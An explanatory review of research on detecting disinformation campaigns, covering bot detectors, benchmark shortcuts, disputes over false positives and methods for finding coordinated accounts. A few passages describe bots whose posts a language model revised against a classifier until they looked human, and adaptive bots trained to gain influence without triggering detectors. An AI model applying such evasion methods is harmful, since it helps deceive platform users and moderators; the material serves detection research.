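# Automated detection and characterisation of disinformation campaigns

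## Campaigns, bots and the sources of evidence about them

A disinformation campaign is a sustained, organised effort to mislead people, and most of those that researchers now study run on social media. The people behind them open fake accounts, pay others to post, or program software to post for them. Platforms came under public pressure to act from about 2016, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, used Facebook to try to influence the US presidential election. Academic interest followed and grew quickly after 2018. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviews 125 papers on coordinated accounts alone. Much of this research aims to build software that can pick a campaign out of millions of ordinary posts, describe how it works, or check its claims.

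### Terms

Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan proposed "information disorder" in 2017 as an umbrella term for false or harmful content. Misinformation is false content shared without intent to deceive, such as a bogus cure forwarded by a relative who believes in it. Disinformation is false content spread to deceive. Malinformation is true content used to do harm, such as leaked private messages.

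A campaign is a sustained, organised effort to spread chosen messages, true or false. Social media companies call a covert campaign an influence operation. The European Union calls manipulative campaigns by foreign actors foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), and its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), tracks them. EEAS's *The threat landscape* defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour that could damage values, procedures or political processes. The content need not be false, so a foreign state that uses fake accounts to push an accurate news story is still engaged in FIMI.

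Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) is Meta's term for networks that work together under false identities to mislead people. The company, then called Facebook, introduced the term in July 2018 and has since changed its definition. Mannocci and colleagues quote an early version that covered any group of pages or people who misled others about who they were or what they were doing. By October 2019 the definition required fake accounts to be central to the operation. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic behaviour*, adds the condition that the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic.

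Other companies used different criteria, so whether a network counts as a campaign has depended partly on where it posted. When a Chinese propaganda network known as Spamouflage attacked the Hong Kong democracy movement, Google and Twitter classed it as an influence operation. Reddit found the network's posts low-quality and one-sided but saw no breach of its rules.

A bot is an account run entirely or mostly by software, though researchers have never agreed on the boundary. Some definitions in the literature review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) include semi-automatic accounts, and the review uses the separate term "cyborg" for an account run sometimes by a person and sometimes by software. In a human-run fake account, a person posts under a false identity. Researchers often call such people trolls when they work in groups.

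A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to plan and carry out a series of actions. A bot that posts text from a language model is an agent only if the model also determines what the bot does next.

### Software on both sides

Campaigns and investigators now use much the same tools. Linvill and Warren (*Digital Yard Signs*, 2024) found at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to write replies to real users' posts before the 2024 US elections. The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026) counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) in 2025, where an incident is a single deceptive action that may be part of a campaign. Of these, 147 (27%) involved AI tools, up from 41 the year before. The EEAS does not monitor every region or language and calls its sample selective, so these figures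 describe only the incidents it found, not FIMI as a whole.

Journalists at the Romanian outlet Context.ro wrote their own software to search TikTok before Moldova's 2025 election. They found over 100 accounts that had posted 2,000 pro-Russian clips, and dozens of these accounts carried almost nothing but AI-generated video (Biro, *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections*). In *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent carry out the investigation. They gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 social-media data and DISARM, an open catalogue of the techniques that influence operations use. The model chose a technique, wrote down what traces it should leave, queried the data for them and used the result to choose the next technique. People reviewed the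 findings at the end.

### Four questions a detector may answer

People speak of "detecting disinformation" as if it were one task. In practice developers build systems to answer one of four questions:

- **Is this account automated?** A bot detector scores accounts one at a time. Botometer, the tool that many studies of Twitter relied on, used more than 1,000 features of an account, among them its profile, its followers, its wording and the intervals between its posts.
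- **Are these accounts coordinated?** Coordination detection looks for groups of accounts whose actions are more alike than chance or shared interest would explain, for example accounts that keep retweeting the same posts.
- **What techniques and stories do they use?** The answer is a description, such as "these accounts flood comment sections with claims that the election will be cancelled".
- **Is this claim false?** Here a person or a system compares a statement with evidence. Some claims are contested: informed and careful checkers give different verdicts on them, or the verdict changes as evidence arrives.

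Knowing that an account is a bot reveals little about whether its posts are true. Many bots post accurate information. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026) notes that businesses and publishers use bots to share content, collect news and answer customers.

Paid humans can run a whole campaign. Before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, an operation with ties to Moscow recruited people to post on TikTok and Facebook, and reporters from the BBC and the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă joined it undercover. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traced 28,708 posts to 253 inauthentic accounts, with about 55 million views (*Paid to post*, 2025). Russian-speaking "curators" held nightly audio calls and set each participant a daily quota. They used Telegram bots to manage the participants. The bots handed out tasks and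 collected links to the finished posts, which the curators used to calculate pay. The curators told participants to write each post in their own words but to copy the hashtags exactly. Later they reportedly dropped the shared hashtags too, which removed one of the easier traces for detecting coordination.

China's government has used people on a far larger scale. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that its employees write about 450 million fabricated posts a year, mostly to distract readers rather than argue with them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*. The national figure is extrapolated from the leaked emails of a single county, so it is much less certain than the fact that employees write such posts.

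Coordination is often open and honest. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend, and many seats stayed empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), since the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users.

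Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, collected 11 million tweets from 1.2 million users and scored coordination by how similar users' retweets were. The most coordinated communities were small groups of activists and political antagonists, including campaigners for women born in the 1950s and opponents of a tax called the loan charge. Coordination had almost no relation to Botometer scores.

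Among the campaigners for 1950s women, automation scores rose with coordination while propaganda fell, according to *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021). These users may have used software to promote an honest cause. A bot detector would be more likely to flag them than a propaganda detector would. Coordination detection cannot settle whether such a group is authentic. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had good results in finding coordinated groups but only limited success in telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones.

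### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, researchers compare its output with a set of labels that they treat as correct, the ground truth. Every account then falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are campaign accounts that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are campaign accounts that it misses. False positives (FP) are ordinary accounts that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are ordinary accounts that it leaves alone. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

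- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged accounts that really belong to a campaign.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of campaign accounts that the detector flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of ordinary accounts that the detector flags by mistake.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single figure that is high only if precision and recall both are.

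Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of real cases among everything examined. Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to a campaign, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It makes 9,500 correct flags and 49,500 false ones, so its precision is about 16% and its F1 is 0.28. Its accuracy is still 95%, but that figure is of little use to a moderator who has to decide whom to suspend. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

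Base rates vary widely between real collections of accounts. Tseng and colleagues worked with two. The first contained the 30,297 accounts that had commented on a set of Moldovan Telegram channels, and investigators had verified 584 of them as bots. The second came from X and contained 617 campaign accounts and only 157 ordinary ones after the researchers had narrowed it to posts about one Chinese dissident. The table shows how the imaginary detector, with its 95% recall and 5% false positive rate, would perform on all three populations.

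| Accounts | Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (worked example) | 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 30,297 on Telegram (Tseng and colleagues) | 1.9% | 555 | 1,486 | 27% |
| 774 on X (Tseng and colleagues) | 80% | 586 | 8 | 99% |

The detector is the same in each row, so 99% precision on a test set full of campaign accounts does not show how a detector would perform on a live platform.

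Most bot detectors return a score and leave the researcher to choose the cut-off. A low cut-off misclassifies more people as bots, and a high one misses more bots. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) reports that earlier studies had put the cut-off anywhere between 2.5 and 4 on Botometer's scale from 1 to 5, and it repeats its own calculation at every step of 0.1 in that range. Botometer could score only 66.9% of the 96,836 accounts in the study that had endorsed cancer misinformation, mostly because the others had disappeared or Twitter had suspended them. If Twitter suspends bots more readily than people, bots will be over-represented among the unscored accounts.

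The French study *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) shows how badly a cut-off can fail. The researchers manually checked all 272 accounts in their sample that Botometer had scored above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a common cut-off, and suspected 11 of being bots. If they judged correctly, precision was about 4%. The sample was difficult for Botometer because it included people who shared fake news at a very high rate, and the tool takes posting activity into account. But studies of disinformation are likely to include such people.

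### Where the labels come from

All of these measures are only as good as the ground truth, and researchers have four sources of it.

Platform attributions are the most common. A company removes a network, says who it thinks ran it, and sometimes releases the posts and accounts as takedown data. The company can draw on internal evidence, such as login records, that outsiders never see. These labels exclude any campaign that the company did not find, did not count under its own rules, or did not publish. Meta has reported takedowns of more than 200 networks since 2017, a total that includes cyber espionage and organised harassment as well as influence operations, and it says its threat reports do not cover all of its enforcement. Attribution is harder for outside investigators. The EEAS could not attribute 65% of its 2025 incidents to anyone, although it saw signs of links to Russian or Chinese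 networks.

Manual annotation, in which trained people inspect and label accounts or posts, misses whatever the annotators overlook. Analysts had checked each of the Telegram bots by hand, but the agent that Tseng and colleagues built found more than 30 other accounts that behaved like bots. The analysts had started from signals such as heavy and regular commenting, so they may never have looked at a quiet bot. If a benchmark used their labels, a detector that found such an account would be marked down for a false positive.

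Fact-checkers' verdicts do not cover claims that nobody has checked, or campaigns that do not depend on false claims. The second gap may be larger. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what manipulation campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political talk if it came from real supporters. He gave this as the reason the company acts on deceptive behaviour rather than content.

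Simulated data are perfectly labelled because the experimenters decide which accounts belong to the campaign, but the data leave out anything real operators do that the experimenters did not think of.

Researchers have used these labels to benchmark detectors and fact-checking systems, and have built simulations in which language-model agents run the campaign. Other evidence comes from measurements on live platforms, case reports on campaigns that investigators uncovered, fact-checking tools in everyday use, and studies of how often careful checkers agree.

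## Benchmark tests of bot detectors

Most bot detectors are supervised classifiers, programs that learn to tell bots from people using accounts already labelled as one or the other. Developers train them on part of a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled accounts, and test them on the rest. Detectors have scored highly on such tests for more than a decade, but researchers have often found that they do far worse on accounts from outside the benchmark.

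### How a supervised detector works

Botometer is the best-known detector of this kind. A group at Indiana University released it in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, describe how they built and ran it:

1. They started with about 15,000 accounts labelled as bots and 16,000 labelled as human. For each one they downloaded up to 200 of its recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned it.
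2. Software turned each account into a list of numbers, one for each feature. Besides the profile, wording and timing features already mentioned, the list covered the network of retweets and mentions, the popularity of the account's contacts, and the mood of its posts.
3. They trained a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether the account is less than a year old. Training selects the tests that best separate the labelled bots from the labelled humans.
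4. To score a new account, the software computes the same features and runs them through every tree. The more trees that classify the account as a bot, the closer its score is to 1.

The user then chooses a cut-off and treats every account above it as a bot.

Davis and colleagues measured BotOrNot's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BotOrNot reached 0.95, though its developers warned that this was probably too high because the labelled accounts were old. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), in *Botometer 101*, report an AUC of 0.99 for version 4, which the developers trained on 14 datasets with a separate random forest for each type of bot. Because AUC does not depend on the cut-off or on how common bots are, it cannot show what share of flagged accounts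 are bots.

Botometer no longer fetches live data from X (formerly Twitter), which has restricted researchers' access. According to the notes for its software package, *botometer*, the service runs in archival mode and returns scores based on data from before June 2023. An archived score describes an account as it was more than three years ago. Users can still calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* page. OSoMe, the observatory that runs Botometer, also lists a dataset and detection models for newer, AI-powered bot accounts on its *Open Source* page.

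### Detectors that use the network

An operator can rewrite a profile in seconds but has less control over who follows the account. Graph-based detectors use these connections by treating each account as a point in a network, linked to the accounts it follows and the accounts that follow it. A graph neural network starts with a list of features for each account. At every step, it combines the account's features with those of its neighbours, using weights learned in training. After two steps, an account's features also reflect the neighbours of its neighbours. Some versions learn separate weights for each kind of link, so following someone and being followed can count differently.

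Researchers compare most of these detectors on two benchmarks. TwiBot-20 contains 229,573 Twitter users and about 33 million tweets, but only a small fraction of the users have labels, which came from paid crowdworkers. TwiBot-22 has a million users, and *ValueGraph* (2026) notes that TwiBot-22's network also includes tweets and hashtags.

*A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) reports that TwiBot-22's developers labelled its million accounts by combining eight hand-crafted labels with the output of seven older classifiers, rather than having people label each account. It also reports that the resulting labels were 10.5% more accurate than those of TwiBot-20. Even so, a high score on TwiBot-22 partly measures agreement with earlier detectors, and a new detector that corrected their mistakes would be marked wrong for those corrections.

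Good average scores can also hide a group of accounts that every detector gets wrong. *Evi-VN* (2026) reports a test of this on TwiBot-20. The researchers used a dozen neural networks to identify hard accounts, then tested another network that they had left out. A standard graph network was right on 95% of the easy accounts and 45% of the hard ones, which is worse than random guessing. A plain neural network that ignored the links between accounts scored 94% and 51%, so using the links gave no advantage on the hard accounts.

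### Language models as detectors

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, converted each account's data into text and gave it to a language model. They built five predictors and classified each account by majority vote. One predictor used the profile, one used the posts and one used both, while the other two also used the account's neighbours, listed in different orders. ChatGPT did poorly with only 16 labelled examples in its prompt. After the researchers trained it on 1,000 labelled accounts, the ensemble reached an accuracy of 0.899 on TwiBot-20 and 0.769 on TwiBot-22. The best earlier detector in their comparison on TwiBot-20, which combined text with the follow network, had scored 0.876.

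Newer models also struggle without such training. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, asked two of them to classify the accounts in TwiBot-20. GPT-5.4-nano was right 48% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 57%. About 56% of the labelled accounts are bots, so a program that always answered "bot" would do about as well as DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4-nano is a small model, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

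*MAG-Bot* (Zhao and Qi, 2026) splits bot detection among several language-model agents, including ones that specialise in an account's behaviour and its context. On 585 accounts from TwiBot-22, accuracy rose from 0.58 with a single model to 0.70 with multiple agents, and F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.80. However, labelling every account a bot would have scored higher on both measures. The published figures imply that about 72% of the test accounts were bots, so this would have given an accuracy of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.84.

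### Simple rules and failed transfers

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined how complicated a detector has to be to score well. They trained small decision trees, at most four tests deep, on 11 benchmarks and compared them with the best published models. On TwiBot-20, a tree that checked only whether Twitter had verified the account was right 82% of the time, five percentage points below the best model they found.

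The rule works because TwiBot-20's developers began with well-known, verified users, followed the links outwards, and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In Cresci-2017, another popular benchmark, checking only for the word "earthquake" separates humans from bots with 98% accuracy, because the human accounts came from an earlier project on people who tweeted about natural disasters.

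If such rules captured something general about bots, they would also work on other datasets. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on nine of ten benchmarks and tested them on the tenth, leaving out a different benchmark each time. On six of the ten, including TwiBot-20, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on bots and on humans) was between 0.52 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. The forests did better mainly on datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

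Hays and colleagues limited their transfer tests to a few basic counts, such as followers and tweets, because nearly all the datasets contained them. They doubted that a more powerful model would do much better, but Qiao and colleagues have since shown that one can. They trained a language model on 13 older datasets, using profiles and short summaries of each user's posts. They also trained a second network to predict which dataset an account came from, and adjusted the main model to make that prediction harder. This made the model rely less on quirks of individual datasets, such as the earthquake tweets. It scored 0.80 on TwiBot-20, which was not in its training data.

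The table compares results on TwiBot-20. The studies prepared the data in different ways, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ensemble (Feng and colleagues) | 1,000 accounts from TwiBot-20 | 0.90 |
| Best earlier detector (Feng and colleagues) | TwiBot-20 | 0.88 |
| Is the account verified? (Hays and colleagues) | TwiBot-20 | 0.82 |
| Model built to transfer (Qiao and colleagues) | 13 older datasets | 0.80 |
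| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Qiao and colleagues) | No bot-detection training | 0.57 |
| Call every account a bot | None | about 0.56 |
| Random forest (Hays and colleagues) | Nine other benchmarks | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (Qiao and colleagues) | No bot-detection training | 0.48 |

### The dispute over false positives

Poor transfer matters most when researchers use a detector to count bots in a new population, as hundreds of studies have done with Botometer. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer version 3 on 4,134 accounts that should have been easy to classify, including members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that openly identified as bots, and a labelled set made by Botometer's developers. They collected a score for each account every day for three months in 2019.

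The overall AUC was 0.85. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, a published estimate for Twitter as a whole, and applied a cut-off of 0.76 from a study of German politics. Precision was 59% and recall 20%, meaning that about four in ten flagged accounts belonged to humans and Botometer missed four in five bots. When the humans in the sample were all German politicians, precision fell to 24% and recall to 10%. If bots made up 5% of accounts instead of 15%, precision would be about 30% at the full sample's error rates.

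The scores also changed over time, because Botometer uses only an account's latest 200 tweets. During the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots, 7% of the German politicians and fewer than 1% of the American politicians had scores both above and below the cut-off. A study that collected its scores on a different day could have labelled some of the same accounts differently.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, manually checked accounts that Botometer had flagged. They began with the German study that had supplied the 0.76 cut-off. It had reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019, the share was 51.8%. Changes to Botometer may explain part of this increase, since Yang and colleagues say that scores from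 different versions are usually not comparable.

Gallwitz and Kreil ranked the 270,572 flagged followers by score and picked every 2,500th account, 109 in all. They examined each account's posts, conversations, timing and apps, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had posted only one tweet. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account and never got a reply.

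As a second check, they inspected 121 of the 197,971 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots. They found no automation in 116, many of which belonged to doctors, researchers and health organisations. The other five, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs, were partly or fully automated but harmless. Precision was therefore about 4%, close to the figure from the French study of fake-news sharers described earlier.

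Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best estimate of the number of social bots among the German followers is zero, but their evidence does not support so exact a claim. If 3% of the flagged accounts (about 8,000) had been bots, a sample of 109 could still have contained none by chance. They also did not check the accounts that Botometer had classified as human, and manual inspection might miss a carefully run bot.

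Their argument about cut-offs is harder to answer. The cut-off determines how many bots a study finds, so choosing one amounts to assuming how common bots are, which is what these studies set out to measure.

Botometer's developers reply that many users misread the score. Yang and colleagues explain that a score of 0.7 means only that the account looks more like the bots in the training data than an account with a score of 0.3 does, not that it has a 70% chance of being a bot. Botometer gives that probability separately, taking into account how common bots are thought to be. Yang and colleagues also accuse some critics of "cherry-picking" small groups of accounts with high error rates to dismiss the whole field.

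They recommend that researchers score accounts soon after collecting the tweets and label a sample by hand to choose the cut-off. Those who cannot do so should repeat the analysis with several cut-offs. In their own comparison of tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple's shares, the cut-off changed which group had the larger share of tweets from likely bots. It was the cryptocurrencies at 0.5 and Apple at 0.7.

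Yang and colleagues prefer to compare how scores are distributed in different groups of accounts rather than use cut-offs. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already advised against such comparisons, because groups with the same share of bots could have quite different distributions. The developers had suggested that some of the German politicians really did use automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found one who did among the 27 whom Botometer had wrongly flagged, a politician who automatically copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had stopped tweeting.

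The charge of cherry-picking is partly fair for tests on politicians, who are not typical users. It hardly applies to the manual check of the vaccine study, because Gallwitz and Kreil took accounts at regular intervals from the full list of supposed bots. Critics and developers largely agree that researchers should check a sample by hand before they report how many bots they have found, though many published studies did not do this.

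### Why old bots are a poor guide to new ones

A classifier learns whatever happened to separate bots from humans when its training data was collected. In one early benchmark, a collection of spam accounts from 2009 and 2010, Hays and colleagues found that an account's creation date was an important clue. Twitter probably suspended spammers so fast that few active ones were more than a month old. A detector that relied on this clue would miss a bot that had survived for a year or one whose operator had bought an old account.

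Operators can also change their bots to evade detection. Feng and colleagues used language models to rewrite bots' posts and to suggest which accounts the bots should follow or unfollow. In one version, a classifier scored each draft of a post, and the language model kept revising it to look more human. These changes lowered the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection in the era of large language models*, proposes using features that a language model cannot rewrite, such as an account's age and follower count. On 2,432 labelled accounts, a random forest using only such features reached an AUC of 0.977, against 0.830 for one that used text. Rewriting the bots' tweets made the text detector worse but left the other essentially unchanged, because it never used the tweets. But 46% of the humans in this dataset had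 verified accounts, compared with 1% of the bots. The high score may therefore rest on the same kind of shortcut as in TwiBot-20, and X now sells verification to anyone.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, tested detectors against adaptive bots that had learned by trial and error to gain influence without triggering a bot detector. On a private social network built for experiments, 80 of these bots tried to sway human participants on topics such as a wealth tax. The researchers then applied detectors that others had developed on standard benchmarks. About half of the accounts in this comparison were bots, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. A detector trained on TwiBot-20 scored 0.56, and another, trained on the early spam accounts, flagged every account as a bot.

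The participants' own reports did somewhat better when the researchers pooled them, with an accuracy of 0.65. That figure overstates how well the participants did, because the researchers gave more weight to people whose reports had proved correct. A platform could do this only if it already knew whether some of the accounts were bots. Nobody has shown that real campaigns use bots of this kind, so the experiment shows what detectors could miss but doesn't measure what they miss now.

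### From a benchmark to a live platform

Benchmarks are still useful for comparing methods. If two detectors are trained and tested on the same accounts, the one with the higher score uses that data better. The score does not apply to a live platform, where bots may behave differently and where, as in the base-rate example, their rarity alone would lower precision.

The remedy is to label accounts from the population under study. *Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide for social scientists, calls this the best solution for highly accurate detection but says it is often not feasible. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen flagged accounts is enough to estimate precision. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed bots are scattered among all the accounts the detector passed. Gallwitz and Kreil cite a study of the debate over face masks in which researchers checked 500 random users by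 hand and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them. These were false positives, but the researchers could not estimate recall because the sample contained no bots.

Retraining on fresh labels can also improve a detector. When La Gatta and colleagues retrained their detectors on labelled accounts from the experiment, the F1 score of one rose from 0.56 to 0.72, and that of another, built on a language model, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. On a real platform, investigators would first have to find part of the campaign by other means to get such labels.

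## Benchmark tests of methods that find coordinated accounts

A detector that scores accounts one at a time can miss a campaign in which every account looks ordinary. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, give the example of Twitter handles, the changeable usernames that begin with @. One user changing handle is not odd, but a group of accounts is unlikely to keep swapping the same handles by coincidence. In two of the three sets of coordinated accounts for which Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores, most accounts scored as human.

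Researchers therefore began to look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. This approach needs no labelled accounts for training, so it can in principle detect new kinds of campaign. Researchers still need labels to test it, and they usually get them from Twitter's takedowns.

### The standard method

Pacheco and colleagues set out a general procedure that many later studies follow:

1. Choose a trace, a kind of behaviour in which coordination might show. Common traces are shared links, reposts, hashtags, near-identical text and the times of posts.
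2. Drop accounts with too little activity to compare.
3. Turn each account into a vector, which is a list with one number for each item (for example, each link). The number is how often the account used the item, multiplied by a weight that is larger for rare items. A common weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of accounts a and b: Σ(aⱼ × bⱼ) / (√Σaⱼ² × √Σbⱼ²). It is 0 if the two share nothing and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions.
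5. Draw a network with an edge between each pair of similar accounts, and delete the edges below a threshold.
6. Extract clusters, such as every set of accounts that the remaining edges connect.
7. Read the posts in each cluster by hand.

Suppose that accounts A, B and C have each posted ten different links once, and all the links have the same weight. The similarity of two accounts is the number of links they share divided by ten. A and B share eight links, so their similarity is 0.8. A and C share one, which gives 0.1, and B and C share none. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the edge between A and B. These two accounts form a cluster for an analyst to inspect, and C is excluded.

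Pacheco and colleagues tried the procedure on five collections of Twitter data, using a different trace for each. From shared handles, they found six accounts that had rotated among seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts posed as political fundraisers for both sides. From shared images, they identified 315 accounts posting about the Hong Kong protests, in one cluster that supported the protesters and two that opposed them. Reposts separated supporters from opponents of the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria. They also found groups promoting cryptocurrencies, apparently to raise the price before selling, by looking for accounts that posted in the same half-hour periods.

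The fifth trace was the order of hashtags in a day's tweets. Around the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts, all of which had tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump. The app sent the president a message calling for stricter gun laws whenever someone died from gun violence. The network would look the same whether the account holders had chosen to use the app as a protest or one operator had owned all 404 accounts.

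In three of the five cases, the researchers estimated precision by checking flagged accounts by hand, but they could not measure recall.

### Null models

A similarity of 0.8 is strong evidence only if A and B would rarely reach it by chance. If 1,000 links are in circulation and each account picks ten at random, the chance that two accounts share at least eight is less than one in a quadrillion. But if A and B belong to a fan club whose members all pick their ten from the same 13 popular links, two members would share at least eight 58% of the time, so 0.8 would be ordinary. The weights for rare items do not solve this problem, because if the 13 links are equally popular, they all get the same weight and the similarity stays at 0.8.

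A null model describes how similar accounts would be if they acted independently. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, build one from the data. They list every use of an item, with the account in one column and the item in the other, and shuffle the items. This preserves each account's level of activity and each item's popularity but removes any coordination between accounts. In practice they use a faster approximation of this shuffle, which draws 100,000 random similarities for accounts as active as the pair in question. The p-value is (1 + β) / (1 + 100,000), where β is the number of random similarities at least as high as the pair's actual similarity. A small p-value means that popularity and activity alone would rarely make two accounts so similar.

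Silva and colleagues show how much account activity can matter, using two pairs of accounts from data on a Cuban campaign. Both pairs had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, but the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair. Two independent accounts that posted as much as the more active pair would usually have been even more similar. Under the null model, the typical similarity of two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each has used 500. Any fixed similarity threshold would therefore flag many accounts simply for posting a lot.

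This null model still treats everyone as drawing from the same pool of items, which is not true of fans of one singer, for example. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overlap they find may reflect shared interests.

### Takedown data as a benchmark

To measure both precision and recall, researchers need campaign accounts and ordinary accounts from the same conversations. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) provides both for 26 campaigns that a platform had removed and attributed to 16 state actors. The researchers treated about 303,000 control accounts, with more than 13 million posts, as ordinary users. Tseng and colleagues drew on the same takedown data to test their AI agent.

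Seckin and colleagues chose the controls by hashtag. If a campaign account used #election on a certain day, they searched for other accounts that used it that day and collected up to 100 posts from that date by each one. This makes the test harder than one that uses random users as controls, because these controls were discussing some of the same topics. It also creates differences between the groups that have nothing to do with coordination. The data includes every campaign account's full history, sometimes spanning years, but often only a few days of a control's posts. In the Cuban dataset, the campaign accounts average about 9,500 posts each and the controls about 45.

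The labels can also be wrong. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a campaign that used #crypto. A search for that hashtag could bring in a network of cryptocurrency spammers, and the dataset would label them as ordinary users.

In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Luceri, Pantè and colleagues used takedown data from six countries, and controls collected in a similar way, to test thresholds from earlier studies. Those studies had usually set the thresholds by judgement because they had no labels. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, for the earlier thresholds and for those that Luceri and colleagues tuned using the labels.

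| Trace | Earlier setting | Tuned setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting the same accounts very quickly | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Reposting the same tweets | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Sharing the same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Using the same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Posting similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Even the tuned settings gave mediocre results, and an investigator facing an unknown campaign would have no labels to tune them with. Luceri and colleagues got better results by measuring an account's position in the network instead of the strength of its individual edges. Their measure was eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts connected to many well-connected accounts. They also merged the five networks, joining two accounts if any of the traces connected them. Centrality in the merged network gave an AUC of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.77.

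They then used random walks through the merged network to summarise each account's position as 128 numbers, and trained a classifier on labelled accounts to recognise campaign accounts from these numbers. The classifier had an AUC of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.83. A more cautious version had a precision above 0.95. Training this classifier gives up the advantage of needing no labels.

The way researchers collected the data may explain part of these results. The Chinese campaign accounts in this study had about 2,700 tweets each, and the control accounts had about 46. An account with thousands of tweets has many more chances to have an item in common with another account, so a method that selects well-connected accounts may partly be selecting those with many tweets.

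No single trace works for every campaign. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods on all 26 campaigns that Seckin and colleagues had assembled. A method that counted shared reposts failed on the Iranian campaigns and came last overall. The researchers' own method kept a separate network for each of four traces and gave more weight to actions close together in time. It had the best average rank, 3.1 out of 20, on a precision measure that favoured large clusters. A simpler method based on accounts that mentioned the same users at about the same time did almost as well, with an average rank of 3.4.

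### Results from 2026

Silva and colleagues tested their null model on nine of the 26 campaigns, using reposts, hashtags and links. For each pair of accounts, they multiplied the p-values of the three traces, then multiplied the results across all of an account's partners. A lower final product meant a more suspicious account. The average AUC was about 0.75, but it varied widely between campaigns. The method ranked accounts almost perfectly in one Venezuelan campaign (1.00) and nearly as well in the Cuban one (0.97). In one Iranian campaign the AUC was 0.34, so the method usually ranked control accounts as more suspicious than campaign accounts.

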